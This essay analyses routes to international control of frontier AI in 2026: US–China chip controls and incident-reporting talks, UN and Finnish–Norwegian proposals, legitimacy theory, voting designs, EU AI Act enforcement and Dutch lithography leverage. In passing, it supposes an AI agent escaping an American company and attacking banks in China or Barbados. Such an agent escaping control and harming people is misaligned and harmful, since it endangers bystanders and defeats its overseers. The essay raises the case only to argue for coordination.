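The United States cannot regulate Chinese developers directly, but it can restrict the chips they use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese customers could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in other countries instead.

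China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rule, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China could restrict rare earth exports, although this would wreck its trade truce with the United States.

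These controls currently give China little reason to accept a safety rule, because accepting one would not restore its access to the chips. The United States could offer chips in exchange for inspections and a training limit, but the offer may lose value over time. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

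Congress may also make such a bargain harder. In late October, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a data-centre company already accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. If Congress passes these controls, a president will have less freedom to relax them in a deal.

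### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the U.S. announcement refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

The channel has few public rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. During the preparatory talks, American officials proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. If each government decides for itself what meets that standard, it can easily keep an embarrassing accident quiet.

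The White House also limited where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). An international body with power over American developers would almost certainly fit that description.

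On 10 November, Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda for the talks. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, The Straits Times reported. Sharing these practices could help both countries' developers find dangerous behaviour in their models, but neither government would have to act on what it learned. Bessent also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

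Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI in general but no specific military limits. According to the same article, Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise in 2024, that people would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

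Neither government has explained how it would apply the military pledge or check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a commander had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails". However, Xinhua's account does not use the phrase, and Bessent gave details only about the military understanding.

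The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will be urgent then because their truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

So far, the two governments have agreed to exchange warnings, which is much easier than limiting development. If an AI agent escapes from an American company and begins attacking Chinese banks, a quick call could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. Both countries would benefit from that call even if they were racing each other. A limit on training would require each to give up something valuable and to trust, or verify, that the other had done the same.

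The nuclear hotline of 1963 is an imperfect but useful comparison. Washington and Moscow set it up after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The Soviet nuclear arsenal more than tripled in those nine years. The hotline may have made a misunderstanding less likely, but it did not slow the arms race.

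### Whether two governments would be enough

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, they could apply it to nearly every leading developer without the companies' consent. The June shutdown suggests that an American company would obey a clear order backed by serious penalties, and a Chinese company would have at least as much reason to do so. A company that disagreed could go to court in the United States or lobby in either country, but it could not opt out, as it can with the Standards Authority.

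Governments would still need the industry's expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations article says that people who can test frontier models increasingly work at private companies, and that testers currently get access only when a company grants it. There is also no settled science of what the tests should measure. A regulator could require access by law and hire experts from one developer to examine another's claims, so it would need help from some of the industry's experts but not the agreement of every company.

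Lobbying is a bigger obstacle because it can weaken a government's position before it signs anything. The June order's review period shrank from 90 days to 30, though public evidence does not show how much the companies influenced that change. Nvidia has an interest in opposing chip controls and slower development. Trump personally lobbied its board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned over the scandal, and the board did so after 11 days.

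Moving abroad would be a slow and expensive way to escape a limit. A developer would need another country with enough chips and electricity, and most new AI compute is going to the United States. Its employees might also still be bound by their home country's law. Since 2022, for example, US citizens have needed a licence to support some advanced chipmaking in China, wherever they live. China has also tried to keep control of companies that leave. The AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, but when Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal.

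Openly released models are harder to control because a government can forbid its developers to publish another one, but it can't recall copies that people in other countries have already downloaded. American export controls generally don't cover information freely available to the public. Aerdts said that open models were approaching the level of the best closed ones, so an agreement would need to stop new releases early. A limit on training could still slow the next generation, because someone with a downloaded model would need a great many chips to turn it into a more advanced one.

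Both governments also want to lead, which would remain a problem even if every company supported a limit. Bessent argues that keeping American developers ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Beijing could see a limit agreed while the United States is ahead as a way to keep China behind, particularly if the chip controls stayed in place.

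In the United States, some developers are now asking for more regulation than their government will impose. Amodei wants a legal speed limit and OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules, while the administration offers a voluntary accord and opposes global governance. The companies may be less willing to be regulated than they sound, and Anthropic's own draft would make it hard to halt a model. But even a unanimous request from American developers would not by itself produce an international limit, because the US government would still have to agree to one and persuade China to do the same.

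## The United Nations route: a body backed by states with few frontier developers

Countries with hardly any frontier developers have also called for an international AI body. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. The next day, the Dutch government published a version listing 21 countries. Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

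Canada's Cohere is probably the best-known developer in any of these countries. Their governments have very little frontier development at home to forbid, so they would have to persuade other states to accept the body's authority or find something to withhold from those that refuse.

### From New York to Bridgetown

In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders asked companies to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

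The request for an institution is cautious. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the leaders did not create an agency or say where the thresholds should be. Even if governments built the institution as described, it would respond to a dangerous new capability by calling a meeting, where states would still have to decide what to do.

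The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Some of them may have wanted a different process rather than no agreement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported. France organised its own declaration in November.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing European law and the laws against computer hacking. His objection is persuasive for the July attack on Hugging Face, which harmed an identifiable company, but existing law offers less help with a model that has not yet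 harmed anyone.

Two days after the launch, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Amodei asked for common testing standards, international incident reports and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to develop their own expertise and share good practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation.

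Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He urged governments to set binding rules instead of relying on the companies to regulate themselves.

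The French declaration, known as the Paris Call, followed on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a shared public repository and to consider a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents. Governments also planned confidential channels for whistleblowers. But according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the signatories set no common limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

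On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, supported by independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) says he wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms within their own national approaches, not adopt a single set of rules.

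Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that the hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal with no firm funding, and that there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

Many of the countries that might support it could not yet apply it. A UN official said that high-income countries had about 500 teams able to respond to incidents, while low-income countries had six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. These countries may need the technical help that Chayes and Chayes recommended for treaties in general. Guterres has proposed a fund for this, with an initial target of about $3 billion, but the declaration named no donors.

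### What the existing bodies can do

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, a regular meeting on AI governance. In February 2026, it approved the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel summarises evidence about civilian AI but does not tell governments what to do.

The panel's first thematic brief, published on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian call, warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Guterres invited experts at frontier AI companies to engage with the panel (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The panel needs developers to accept such invitations because it can't require them to show it anything.

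The Global Dialogue, which cannot adopt binding rules, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never joined an AI debate before.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed another body, a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would help countries develop AI, share the benefits more widely and align rules and technical standards. That might attract governments that want chips and training more than inspections. The body would also give Beijing influence over the standards, so the United States seems unlikely to join.

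| Body or meeting | Who takes part | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, who serve as individuals | Assess evidence and warn governments | It has no right to inspect developers |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and other groups | Discuss policy and compare national approaches | It cannot adopt binding rules |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Make recommendations, create bodies and open treaty talks | It cannot impose AI rules on states |
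| UN Security Council | 15 states | Order binding measures against threats to peace | The United States or China can veto them |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation, as China proposed it | States that choose to join | Coordinate development aid and standards | The proposal included no system of inspections |
| Geneva AI summit, planned for 2027 | Governments, companies and researchers | Negotiate declarations and announce promises | Earlier summits in the series produced voluntary commitments |
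| G20 under the British presidency, 2027 | Large economies, including the United States and China | Negotiate a common political position | It works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions |

The General Assembly could open negotiations on an AI treaty without American or Chinese consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a precedent. In 2017, 122 countries voted for it, and it took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined. Supporters hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, but it has not given its members any authority over the existing arsenals.

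### Accepting a body and having reason to accept it

Supporters of a UN body often say it would have a legitimacy that a deal between Washington and Beijing would lack. Legitimacy can mean that people accept a body's right to rule or that the body deserves that acceptance, and the two claims need different evidence.

Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn (2019), in *The Legitimacy and Legitimation of International Organizations*, treat legitimacy as a particular audience's belief that a body exercises its authority appropriately. The audience may judge the body by its procedures, such as who votes and whether it explains its decisions, or by its performance. It may also care how much authority the body has. A developer might accept the scientific panel's advice but challenge the same experts if they could order it to stop a training run.

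In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane asked when an international body deserves support. On their account, it needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, keep to its own procedures and goals, and release enough information for outsiders to judge and challenge its work. They didn't think state consent was enough, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states may have little real choice about joining.

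On this view, a large membership does not by itself give a UN body the right to rule. Support from Norway, Canada and Germany would strengthen its claim to authority, while American refusal would weaken that claim over American developers. But those developers can also harm people in other countries. An American company's AI agent could attack a bank in Barbados, whose customers have no vote in the United States and no say in how it regulates the company. Prime Minister Mia Mottley raised a similar case in Bridgetown and said the developer should pay.

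Fair procedures can also produce bad results, and unfair ones can produce good results. If every UN member had an equal vote and the majority approved a test that dangerous models could easily pass, the process would be fair, but the body would protect nobody. A secret agreement between the United States and China to stop a dangerous line of research might make other countries much safer, although nobody had consulted them. Those countries could reasonably welcome the result and still object to the two powers making later decisions in the same way.

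In experiments reported in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Tallberg told people in four countries different things about international bodies dealing with the economy, security and climate. Both procedures and performance affected whether respondents considered a body legitimate. No single quality explained the results, so a UN body probably couldn't make up for poor performance simply by admitting more members.

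People also take cues from those they already know. In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Dellmuth and Tallberg reported two experiments with nearly 10,000 people in three countries. Statements by national governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than statements by the international organisations did, and criticism had more effect than praise. This is a disadvantage for a UN body, since Trump attacked the idea of global control over AI at the General Assembly in September, according to The Journal's *We will slow down as much as necessary*.

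These experiments were not about an AI body, and they measured opinion rather than compliance. A frontier developer's executives and home government have more to lose than a survey respondent, so they may refuse to obey a body even if they consider it fair.

### How many votes a developer's home state should have

Most countries have had little part in AI governance so far. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them and only seven had joined all of them. An organisation open to every country would correct this imbalance, but most of its support could then come from states with few frontier developers.

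The United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but only two of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. A majority of states without frontier developers could vote for strict limits that would affect them little, or demand that developers share their technology. Similar terms kept the United States and several other industrial states out of the original seabed treaty.

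One compromise is to require two majorities. When members of the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, cannot reach consensus, a decision needs support from 60% of the member countries and from donors that provide 60% of the contributions. If an AI body used shares of compute instead of contributions, the United States, with 72%, could block any decision alone, while China, with 10%, could not. China would be unlikely to accept that. The body could give both countries a veto, but they could then use it to protect themselves from inspections, as they could under MIRI's draft treaty.

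Different voting rules for different tasks might work better. All members could have an equal say in what counts as a reportable incident, because an accident could affect any of them. The home states of frontier developers could have more weight in decisions about training limits, which they would have to enforce. Poorer countries would give up some influence, so they might want guaranteed access to the resulting technology in return.

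Huw Roberts and three colleagues linked to the University of Oxford argued in *Global AI Governance: Barriers and Pathways Forward* (2024) that competition between states and disagreement over priorities were serious barriers to a new global institution. They thought better coordination among existing institutions was more realistic than creating a powerful central body. The events of 2026 mostly support their judgement, although the Hugging Face attack led more governments to ask for a new institution.

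### Access to the European market

States that cannot regulate a foreign developer in its home country, such as the United States, can still set conditions for selling to their own citizens. At Bridgetown, President Macron argued that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI think tank Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

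The EU's AI Act is the best working example. Since August 2025, developers that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to give regulators and other companies certain information about those models. Developers of models above the law's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

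These powers do not depend on a developer's consent. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code, which was published to help developers comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still follow the law when it offers a model in Europe, but it has to show its compliance another way.

At the start of December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. It is too early to know whether officials would withdraw a leading American model that many European businesses used.

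An earlier case in Italy is somewhat encouraging. At the end of March 2023, the Italian privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there. It restored the service four weeks later, after giving users more information about how it used their data, giving them more control over that data, and adding an age check. Italy was a small part of OpenAI's market, but the changes were easy to make and other European regulators might have issued similar orders.

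A limit on development would cost a company much more than required testing. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. The largest fine would be $1.5 billion, and losing the European market would cost $10 billion a year. The company would accept a $200 million testing programme to avoid either penalty, but it would rather leave Europe than accept a pause that would cost it $15 billion in a year.

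As more countries enforced the same condition of sale, a developer would find it harder to replace the lost customers, just as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions penalized outsiders more as membership grew. The EU and the non-European countries that signed the September call account for roughly a quarter of the world economy, about as much as the United States. But the Paris Call has no common risk limits, so making its principles a condition of sale would have little effect unless its members made them stricter.

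The AI Act also generally doesn't cover research and development before a company puts a model on the European market, a gap that matters for pacing. A developer could train a model in Texas, use it to automate its own research and never offer it to Europeans. Control over market access can therefore help a coordinating body obtain tests and incident reports for products on sale, but gives it much less influence over what a developer does internally.

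Small countries could use the same method for narrower demands. Mottley wants buyers to insist, as a condition of purchase, that they can switch off an AI system. A supplier might agree to that for a hospital or power company in Barbados even if it would never let the country decide when the supplier trains its next model.

### When developers or Washington push back

A market-access condition may fail if buyers need the model more than the seller needs their market. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The decision deprived Europeans of a useful product but left Meta with most of its market.

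Governments can withhold models too. In June 2026, Europeans lost access to Anthropic's newest models because of an American order. Days later, Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" and warned that US companies could lose value if they could cut off customers so easily, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also promised more money for the French AI industry.

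In November 2025, Bengio and others urged mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), they wrote that countries unable to build their own models or get the necessary hardware would face a choice "between dependence and weakness". A shared project would reduce Europe's dependence, though slowly, and could give the members of a UN-backed body an alternative supplier. It would also add another frontier developer, which would have to follow the limits its owners wanted others to accept.

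The United States could also retaliate through trade. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Two months later, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The threat to withhold chips is especially serious for countries that want to build their own AI.

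The US government could also put personal pressure on officials. In December 2025, it barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped write the EU's digital rules. That year it also sanctioned the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, which more than 100 states have joined but the United States has not. Inspectors at a UN AI body could face entry bans or sanctions too if they tried to penalise an American developer.

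The EU is better placed to resist than Canada because its market is much larger. A 2023 law allows it to answer economic coercion with its own restrictions on trade, investment and public contracts. American developers would probably lobby against losing their European customers. But 27 governments with different interests would have to stay united during the dispute, and some of them rely heavily on the United States for defence.

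### The Dutch machines

Europe also has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The Dutch company ASML makes them with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The Netherlands and Germany, which both signed the September call, could in principle stop new machines from reaching the factories that make AI chips.

The Dutch government already controls these exports. Since 2019, under American pressure, it has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China. A restriction aimed at the United States would be much harder. ASML makes the machines' light sources in California, and the United States claims authority under its export law over some foreign products that use American technology. Washington could therefore cut off parts that ASML needs. The restriction would also often fall first on TSMC, which supplies European companies as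 well as American ones.

The effect would also be slow. Factories could keep using the machines they had, though they might struggle without ASML's spare parts and engineers. Developers would keep their existing chips. A ban on new machines would limit the growth of compute over several years, which could help enforce a long-term cap but would do little about a model already in training.

A smaller dispute shows the risk of using such controls. In September 2025, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. That dispute involved simple, cheap chips, whereas one over ASML's machines would affect the most valuable part of the industry. The Netherlands would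 be unlikely to start such a dispute for a UN body unless the rest of the EU, and probably Japan and South Korea, had agreed to share the cost.
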